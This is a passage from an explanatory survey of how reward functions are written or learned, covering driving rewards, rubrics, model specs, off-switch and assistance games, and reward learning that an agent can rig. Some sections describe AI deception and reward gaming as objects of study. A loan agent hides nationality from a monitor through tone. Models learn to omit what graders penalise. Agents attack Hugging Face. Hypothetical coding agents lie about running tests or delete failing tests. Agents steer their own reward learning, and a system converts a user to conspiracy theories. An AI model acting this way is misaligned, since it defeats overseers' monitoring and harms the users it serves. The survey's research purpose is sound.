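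There is also some evidence that seeing results helps overseers resist persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated consequences of an AI's advice. Flattery is a single-step hack, which MONA cannot prevent. Farquhar and colleagues would rather help overseers judge better in advance, because approval based on simulated results can reward a multi-step hack. A designer therefore has to decide whether the greater risk is an overseer who misjudges an action or an agent that can manipulate its results.

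Byrnes has a further doubt that better judges would not resolve. An AI has to form expectations about the future to predict what an overseer will approve, and it may come to care about the future as a side effect. It could then behave well under review for as long as that served its aims. Byrnes assumes, however, that advanced AI will learn roughly as a brain does, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to systems built on language models.

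### Whether to score private reasoning

Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer or act, and developers often hide it from users. Stuhlmüller and Byun's version of process supervision has people supervise the reasoning steps, while Karnofsky's version scores only the final proposal. Byrnes remarks that a proposal is itself the outcome of hidden thinking, so calling Karnofsky's version "process-based" is a little misleading. Scoring the reasoning as well would let an overseer catch a correct answer that rests on bad logic, as Uesato and colleagues did in mathematics.

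The main argument against grading a model's reasoning is that the model can satisfy the grader by leaving out what the grader dislikes while behaving the same way. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it does not show private reasoning to automated graders during training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

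Their loan experiment may not be an example of this, even though the agent hid nationality from a monitor that read everything it wrote. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and encoded it in its tone. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training began. The reward for correct decisions was apparently enough to teach it this code.

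Keeping graders from seeing a model's private reasoning removes one incentive for the model to conceal things, but not every incentive. Ordinary training that rewards the final answer also strengthens the reasoning that led to it, so that reasoning can still change in ways that nobody chose or scored.

The policy does preserve useful evidence about models' motives. Wijk and colleagues could estimate the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face because the agents had written about them in their reasoning. If a developer trained models to stop expressing such motives, later investigators might find fewer mentions of them, and they couldn't tell from the reasoning alone whether the motives were gone.

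## Fixing the quantity in advance

A designer who writes a reward function has to say in general what they approve of before training starts, which an overseer who approves actions one at a time never has to do. Suppose the designer of the coding agent proposes to subtract 5 points for each failing test and 2 points for every 100 lines changed. Anyone who reads this rule can object that it ignores leaked passwords, and can use it to score past or imaginary repairs without training anything. The user can dispute whether a failing test is as bad as 250 changed lines, and an outsider can later check whether the developer kept to the rule. A written rule also stays the same until somebody edits it, whereas a reward model fitted to people's comparisons may change when new comparisons arrive.

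Writing the scoring rule down doesn't protect its inputs, so an agent that can alter the tests can still get a good score for a bad repair. The designer also has to choose the right rule.

### From a task to a formula

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recounts the advice in standard textbooks to reward outcomes rather than the behaviour that designers expect will lead to them. Designers often ignore this advice because outcomes can arrive late and give the agent little to learn from. They add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. This can change which policy is best, as the waypoint reward did in Van Roy's example.

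A designer can shape the reward safely by choosing a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adding γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to each step's reward. If Φ is the number of passing tests and there is no discount, the agent gains 1 point when it repairs a test and loses 1 when it breaks one, so breaking and repairing the same test gives no net reward. A plain bonus of 1 for each repaired test would reward the agent every time it did this. Knox and colleagues advise designers to write the true reward first and keep any shaping separate.

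*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure intended to help non-experts write the true reward. The designer starts by describing the task in ordinary language, then lists every objective they can think of and asks why each one matters. They ask the same about each answer until they reach objectives that matter for their own sake. For a driver, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to "minimize time". For the coding agent, "pass the tests" and "keep the change short" might both lead to "avoid defects".

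The designer then finds measurable outcome variables for these fundamental objectives. Trip duration is easy to measure, but collisions are harder. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, though braking hard to avoid a collision also produces a high reading. If an agent could game one variable, they recommend using several, chosen so that gaming all of them at once would require roughly the behaviour the designer wants.

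### Counting the same good twice

The list of variables will usually contain both causes and effects. Suppose the user of the coding agent cares only about defects that customers report later, and each one is worth −10 points. Suppose also that each failing test leads to 0.5 such defects on average, and every 100 changed lines lead to 0.2. The table compares two repairs.

| | Repair A | Repair B |
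|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | 1 | 0 |
| Lines changed | 100 | 400 |
| Expected defects | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Score: −10 per defect | −7 | −8 |
| Score: −10 per defect and −5 per failing test | −12 | −8 |
| Score: −5 per failing test and −2 per 100 lines | −7 | −8 |

Repair A is better because it leads to fewer defects, but adding a penalty for failing tests reverses the ranking. The penalty for defects already includes the harm that a failing test does, so the combined score counts this harm twice and the harm from a long change only once. An agent trained on that score would rewrite large parts of the program to fix one more test, leaving the user with more defects.

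Decision analysts have long warned about this. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, gives the example of a pipeline operator who wants fewer accidents because accidents kill people and damage the environment. The operator should score the deaths and the damage, not the number of accidents.

Shi and Knox treat the choice as a graph problem. Each variable is a point with a cost, such as that of measuring it, and arrows run from causes to effects. A selection covers a variable if it includes that variable, or if the variable has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The designer looks for the selection with the lowest total cost that covers every variable they want to account for. If counting failing tests and counting lines each cost 1 unit, and waiting a month for defect reports costs 5, the lowest-cost way to cover defects is to score tests and lines and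 leave defects out. In larger graphs, the selection must include at least one variable on every path from the root causes to the variables of interest, and a standard network-flow algorithm quickly finds the lowest-cost one.

This can produce the opposite of what the pipeline article recommends, because the algorithm may keep the causes and drop the effect. Dropping the effect does no harm in the last row of the table, since the two causes fully determine the expected number of defects. But that holds only while the graph's arrows describe what the agent does. The graph was accurate for programmers who left the tests alone, but if the agent deletes a failing test, the count of failing tests falls and the defects remain.

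Overlap can also be partial. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both penalties include damage to the car, but the collision penalty also includes injuries, and the repair penalty also includes ordinary wear. They propose separating the shared part and counting it once. Similarly, if a long change also takes up a reviewer's time, the coding agent's designer can reasonably add a small length penalty to the defect penalty, provided the length penalty reflects only that time.

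### Fitting the weights

In the last step, the designer multiplies each chosen variable by a weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, Shi and Knox ask a person to compare imaginary histories. With two variables, only the ratio of the weights matters. If the user would accept 200 more changed lines to fix one more test, a failing test weighs at least as much as 200 lines. If they would refuse 400, it weighs at most as much as 400, and the designer should next ask about 300. With more variables, each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the method picks questions that cut through the middle of the remaining region. For n variables, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate.

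Because the method skips any question that earlier answers have settled, the answers can't contradict one another. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means a careless answer may go unnoticed. If the user wrongly refuses the 200 lines, every later question will concern smaller numbers. The procedure also assumes that the designer knows the causal graph and that a weighted sum can represent the person's preferences. Shi and Knox prove results about its efficiency but report no experiments, so it isn't yet known whether non-experts would write better rewards with it.

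### What designers do in practice

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied 10 of them in detail, usually by corresponding with the researchers. They were confident that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

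One of their tests requires no training. They calculated the returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crashing car the higher return.

They also calculated how much risk each reward function would accept. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

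10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

so p is 5/6, and the reward favours driving even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted such figures into kilometres per collision and compared them with accident statistics. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The most cautious one would still have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

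The papers described research systems, one of the nine for a racing game, so these figures don't describe cars on public roads. A designer might also choose a small crash penalty deliberately, because a large one may teach an agent early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should still contain the right penalty, and that a designer can start training with a smaller one and raise it as the driving improves. In all eight cases where researchers explained how they had chosen their rewards, they had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained agent behaved acceptably.

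Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Their experiments used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as little time as possible hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

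Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A reward that works well with one training set-up may therefore work badly with another, and a designer who tunes a reward by watching agents learn is partly fitting it to the set-up.

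They then gave 30 people an hour to write a reward function and choose a training algorithm for the same task. The best policy under the submitted reward solved the task for 83% of them when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when the two were in opposite corners. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked with neighbouring corners, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test of overfitting, since a reward can do worse with one algorithm and better with the others.

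The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how the ratings would add up, which in effect confuses reward with value. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step, because walking to the food risks thirst and a reward of −1.

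Most participants were students, including seven undergraduates, and they worked on a single toy problem, so the failure rates may not apply to professional teams. On the other hand, the task had only four numbers to set and a known right answer, two advantages that real tasks usually lack.

### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

These mistakes are easier to see in whole histories than in single steps. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of histories, or lotteries over histories, and the designer calculates which of each pair has the higher expected return under the proposed reward and discount factor. The score is

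σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Muslimani and colleagues use the driving returns above (10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash) and add a lottery with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. A person would probably rather stay parked. The reward and the person agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score treats all pairs alike, so a designer who saw only 0.67 wouldn't know that the one disagreement was over accepting a 10% chance of a crash.

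The score tests the discount factor along with the reward. Suppose a hasty repair earns 5 points now but causes a defect that loses 10 points 100 steps later. Without a discount, the repair's return is −5, which is worse than doing nothing. With γ = 0.99, the defect subtracts about 3.7 points, so the return is about 1.3 and the hasty repair ranks above doing nothing. The reward is the same in both cases, but a person who prefers no repair to a hasty one agrees only with the undiscounted ranking. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the score unchanged. Adding a potential also leaves it unchanged, provided the task has no fixed end and the histories in each pair start in the same way.

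The score uses a person's preferences and needs no "true" reward for comparison. Muslimani and colleagues tested it with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty task. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 histories, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. The test was favourable to the score, because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure of success that the researchers used to judge the choices.

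*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags, and one of the researchers supplied the preferences by watching pairs of videos. Agents trained on the rewards of the six people who saw the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the five who saw only the returns of each pair. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true difference could be much smaller. Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average. The researchers then had software choose the weights that maximise a smooth version of the score, which is close to learning a reward from people.

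### Written specifications for language models

Developers of language models also write down what they want in at least three forms, and in each form the grader has access to only part of what the model did.

The simplest quantity to fix in advance is whether a checkable answer is correct, which was the main reward DeepSeek used for R1. Another rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Neither rule checked whether the reasoning was sound. An earlier version, trained only with these rules, often mixed languages in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and reported that this slightly lowered performance.

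For tasks without a single right answer, developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical advice, 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grading model takes the conversation, the final reply and one criterion as input, and outputs whether the reply meets that criterion. The score is the total for the criteria met divided by the highest possible total, and it doesn't take into account what happened to any patient.

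Suppose a rubric for the coding agent gives 5 points for fixing the fault, 3 for explaining its cause and −8 for claiming to have run tests it did not run. An agent that fixes and explains the fault but lies about the tests should score (5 + 3 − 8)/8, or 0. If the grader reads only the agent's final message, it can't detect the lie and gives 8/8. The designer therefore has to specify what evidence the grader sees as well as the criteria it applies.

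HealthBench uses rubrics for evaluation, but in 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used them as rewards for training. They tried adding up separate verdicts on each criterion, and they tried having the grader give one overall mark after seeing the whole rubric. The overall mark generally worked better, but it loses some of the benefit of a written rule because it doesn't show how much each criterion contributed.

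The third form is a public document that describes how a model should behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to provide such a document. These documents let outsiders debate the rules and point to violations, but they contain no numbers, so developers need another way to turn them into a reward. In a method OpenAI described in December 2024, the grading model used during reinforcement learning receives the user's request, the model's answer and the relevant safety rules, and scores how well the answer follows the rules. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write training examples and rank possible responses.

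In both cases, the evaluated quantity is a grading model's judgment of whether a response fits the text, and capable graders can disagree. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as helping a business and treating people fairly. Three leading models agreed only moderately on whether responses to some of these requests complied with OpenAI's document. A developer who replaces the grader with a newer model may therefore change the reward without changing the specification.

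### What the designer leaves out

The main objection to fixing the quantity in advance is that designers omit things they didn't think of. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a reward that leaves out passengers' comfort gives a smooth ride and a violent one the same score. Strong optimisation can make such omissions worse. Experience in business suggests that they are common. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research finding that firms often consider too few criteria when comparing strategies, and *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007), a guide for decision analysts, warns that listing all the fundamental objectives takes time, creativity and hard thought.

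Careful weighting can't make up for something missing from the list. If nobody thought to include leaked passwords, no choice of weights for tests, lines and defects will penalise a leak, and a person comparing histories described only by those three numbers won't see that one happened. Someone who watches full recordings might notice a leak, but only if it occurs in one of them.

Defenders reply that a designer can test a written specification and revise it before use, as DeepSeek did with mixed languages. Software can help by looking for situations that expose a fault. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes driving scenarios to the designer. In simulations, the method led to better rewards than choosing scenarios at random or by apparent difficulty. One of the most useful scenarios, a nearly empty road with two other cars, seemed easy but caused the automated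 car to crash.

Booth and colleagues' participants also went wrong by revising a reward after watching an agent. Knox and colleagues distinguish between two reasons for such a revision. If the agent's behaviour shows the designer that they left out something they care about, changing the reward corrects the specification. If the designer changes it only because the agent is learning slowly, the change belongs in a separate shaping term.

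Language models can now write a reward as a short program, train an agent on it, and revise it based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods on simulated robots and builds two better ones from simple parts. But high scores often came with unwanted behaviour. On tasks that required a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much, which showed that the benchmark was at fault. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

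The raters were two of the researchers, and they agreed less about naturalness than about whether the robot had completed its task. Still, few people would dispute the verdict on the robot that hurt the patient. That example shows a limit of testing. Force is hard to see on video, so a reviewer who watched the clip could have approved the robot's behavior. Revision works when someone notices the fault, but a designer who forgot to include force in the reward may also forget to measure it in the test. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent allow for such gaps by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

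## Learning the quantity from people

An agent that can treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants can also learn from people's corrections, demonstrations and choices. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for building AI systems that learn this way. Such a system would aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what they are. Since people can tell it more, Russell expects it to ask questions, accept correction and avoid acts it can't undo.

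### Why an uncertain system would defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, makes this argument with a simple model. A robot aims to maximise a person's utility, but it doesn't know how much a particular action is worth to them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives switching off a utility of 0.

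Suppose the coding agent finds a folder that looks unused. It thinks there is a 90% chance that deleting the folder would benefit the user by 10 points, and a 10% chance that the folder holds the only copy of something important, so that deleting it would cost 50. If the user knows which is true, the agent's options have these expected values:

- delete the folder: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
- do nothing: 0
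- ask the user: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Asking is best because the user will stop the deletion only if it would do harm. If the user is perfectly reliable and asking itself loses no utility, asking is at least as good as acting without asking or doing nothing. This holds for any beliefs about the action's utility U, since E[max(U, 0)] is never less than E[U] or 0.

Real users make mistakes. If the user answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 9 − 14e, which is better than deleting only when e is below about 36%. If the agent becomes 99% sure that the folder is useless, deleting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.4e, so it should ask only when e is below about 5%. *The Off-Switch Game* therefore assumes that the robot is uncertain and that the person is at least somewhat rational. A robot that is certain what the person wants can do without an off switch only if it is right,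 and it has just as little reason to ask when it is mistaken.

The case for avoiding irreversible acts is similar. Suppose the user is away until tomorrow, and archiving the folder until then subtracts 1 point. If the user is reliable, archiving it and asking tomorrow is worth 8 points, twice as much as deleting it today.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a general form, which researchers now call an assistance game. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act and infers the reward function they are maximising. The paper points out two problems with having a robot do this and then adopt that reward function as its own. A robot that watches people get coffee in the morning may learn to get coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible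 teaches the robot little, because they never show it where the spare coffee is or what to do if something goes wrong.

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot, who receive the same reward. Formally, it consists of

⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, A^H and A^R are the actions available to the person and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is a set of possible reward parameters, and R(*s*, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward if the true parameter is θ. P₀ is a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor. The game begins with a random draw from P₀. Only the person observes θ, but both see the state and each other's actions at every step.

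The robot learns only θ. The designer has to supply the rest, including the form of R, the set Θ and the prior. The robot also needs a model of how the person would behave for each θ, or it couldn't conclude anything from their behaviour. For the coding agent, the designer might write

R = −θ × (failing tests) − (1 − θ) × (hundreds of lines changed)

and let the agent learn θ, a number between 0 and 1, from the user's own edits. As with hand-set weights, no value of θ can penalise a leaked password, however many edits the agent observes.

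Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps make office supplies to show why the person would teach the robot. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. The robot initially treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

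Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly more valuable. A person who thinks only about their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, averages the possibilities to get 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each gives a higher combined value whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

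What the robot infers depends on its model of the person. If it assumed that people make one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, two staples would imply an average θ of 1/6, not 1/4. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better from a demonstrator who set out to teach than from one who simply performed the task well. It learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be good but imperfect. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behaviour, and it can't distinguish between reward functions that have the same best path if it expects perfection.

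For a long time, researchers could solve only small assistance games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is fully rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackled a much larger game, set in Minecraft, with about 10^400 possible goals. Only the person can see the plan of the building they want, and the reward depends on how much closer the person's and assistant's actions bring the structure to that plan. The researchers tested the assistant with a simulated person, on buildings it hadn't seen in training. The assistant accounted for about 27% of the goal and was more effective than one trained with a carefully tuned standard algorithm.

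This shows that an assistance game can work with far more than a handful of possible rewards. But all 10^400 goals are buildings, and the designers chose the measure of progress, so an assistant trained in this game couldn't learn that a player would rather build alone.

### A written reward as evidence

Uncertainty doesn't always make a robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once a robot can learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ. Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) therefore has the robot infer what the designer might have meant and then plan cautiously.

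In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She doesn't consider lava, and there is none in the environment she has in mind. The method assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in that environment, by her own true standards:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote, w* is the set she would really endorse, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. φ(ξ) describes the features of a path ξ, such as how much of each terrain it crosses. The average is over the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w* from w̃.

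Suppose Alice could write either a penalty or a bonus for crossing grass. If she dislikes grass, the penalty leads to a path worth −6 to her and the bonus to one worth −9. If she likes grass, these values are reversed. With β = 1, she writes the reward that matches her preference with probability 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 95%. So if she writes a penalty, a robot that began undecided becomes 95% sure that she dislikes grass. No path in M̃ crosses lava, so her true preference about lava doesn't affect the value of any path. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay as they were, even though Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0.

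Now suppose the robot encounters lava. The direct route has 4 steps on dirt and 2 on lava, while a detour has 10 steps on dirt. Each dirt step is worth −1 point, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava step being worth +20 or −20.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as written, with lava at 0 | −4 | −10 |
| If lava is worth +20 | 36 | −10 |
| If lava is worth −20 | −44 | −10 |
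| Average of the two possibilities | −4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −44 | −10 |

A robot that follows the written reward crosses the lava, and so does one that maximises the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. In their simulations, this greatly reduced the number of runs in which the robot touched lava. It helped even when the robot had no lava detector and relied on 50 numerical measurements of each square. It was less effective when the written reward used a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, since the classifier could label lava as a target.

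A robot that plans for the worst case will avoid anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. The choice of zero point also matters when planning for the worst case, although it doesn't when maximising an average. To identify the worst case, the robot has to compare each route with some standard, such as a typical path in the designer's environment. The robot also needs to know which situations the designer considered. If it wrongly believed that the designer had thought about lava, it would treat her silence as a sign that lava is harmless.

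### Comparing clips of behaviour

People who can't write a reward function can often tell which of two attempts is better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers showed people pairs of short video clips, where each clip contained one segment of a history. People could choose the clip they preferred, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them.

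The researchers then fitted a reward model r̂ that gives a number to each step. Muslimani and colleagues write the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σ r̂(s¹, a¹)) / [exp(Σ r̂(s¹, a¹)) + exp(Σ r̂(s², a²))]

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, just as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%. Training adjusts r̂ to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

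This method also assumes in advance that people prefer clips with higher total reward and don't care when in the clip something happens. The researchers excluded from the data any pairs that people couldn't compare, but r̂ still gives each clip in such a pair a total, and so ranks them.

The choice of clip limits what people can evaluate. If the coding agent makes an edit that causes a crash an hour after the clip ends, a person watching the clip can account for the crash only if they foresee it. If they do, they are judging the value of the situation at the end of the clip as well as the rewards within it. The formula treats their choice as depending only on the rewards, so the model may learn to reward a step for what it leads to, which can do serious damage, as Van Roy's waypoint example showed.

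Muslimani and colleagues reported in 2026 that most research on learning from comparisons still follows the 2017 method closely, and mainly tries to reduce the number of comparisons or improve the training of the policy. They propose replacing the usual error measure with the smooth version of their alignment score. Suppose somebody picks the wrong clip by accident, and the model's total for the other clip is 10 higher. The usual error for this pair is about 10, so training may change the model a lot to fit the mistake. The new measure never exceeds 2. They prove that, under certain conditions, such mistakes don't change which reward function is best.

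### When a system can steer what it learns

Developers can also keep collecting judgements while the system acts, so that people can correct the reward when the system finds a way to exploit it. But then the system's actions may affect the judgements. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a learning process as a rule ρ that gives a probability P(R | *h*, ρ) to each reward function R after a complete history *h*. An agent that maximises whatever reward function it ends up with gives a policy π the value

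V(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) P(R | *h*, ρ) R(*h*), summed over histories *h* and reward functions R

The policy affects what happens, and also which reward function the agent will use to score it.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, and gives 10 points where the doctor's gives 1. Armstrong and colleagues define two safeguards against steering. A learning process is *unriggable* if the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever policy it follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the history just provides evidence of those facts:

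P(R | *h*, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | *h*), summed over possible environments μ

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. How the parents will answer determines which safeguards hold for the child.

| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Yes | Yes |
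| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker", asking her guarantees 10 points, compared with 1 for asking the father. The child will ask her even if doing so loses a point, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking her is a waste by either standard, since a banker would rather have 10 than 9 and a doctor would rather have 1 than 0.

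If the parents answer independently, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker". But when the parents would disagree, the child's goal depends on whom they ask, so the question can't simply reveal a goal that was already there. A chess example from the same paper shows how harmful this can be. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards for the two results of the toss, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

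Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid version of the career example. In one case, both parents were certain to say "doctor", but the learning process gave each career a probability of one half until the agent asked. The agent therefore learned to go straight for the banker's money without asking. It earned 4.9 points by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor's standard.

Russell's argument predicts that an uncertain agent will ask, but the agent on the grid was better off not asking. It treats the answer as making the doctor's goal correct, whereas the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* asks to learn something that is already true of the person. In an assistance game, θ has a definite value before anyone acts, so the learning is uninfluenceable.

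Any learning process can become uninfluenceable if the agent uses the result the process would have had without the agent's involvement. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. This agent can write in a reward itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that someone *would* have written had it been switched off, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

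The agent then has to work out what would have happened, and the designer may have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it is almost certainly riggable. To prevent the agent from steering the learning process, the designer therefore has to settle much in advance, which learning from people was supposed to avoid.

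### Preferences that change

People's preferences do change, and AI systems can be part of the reason. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the fixed θ of an assistance game with a θ that can change at every step:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The system's action can now affect the person as well as the world. θ stands for anything in the person's state of mind that affects their evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the framework does not specify which one should be used to evaluate a given step.

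In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him believe them at the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state of mind. The two versions of Bob rate the system's actions as follows.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

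Suppose the system acts for three steps. Whether it should convert Bob depends on which of his preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Always leave him alone | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| His initial preferences | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| His preferences at each moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| His final preferences | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

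The rule that uses Bob's initial preferences protects him here, while the other two favour converting him. Under the moment-by-moment rule, the system would leave him alone if there were only two steps, since 20 is more than 0. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. A system that plans far enough ahead under the moment-by-moment rule will bring about the change if the person's long-run average reward can be higher after it than the best average without it.

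Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead to bad results. If Bob is a believer at the start, this rule favours keeping him one, and converting him back if he changes his mind. It can even make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

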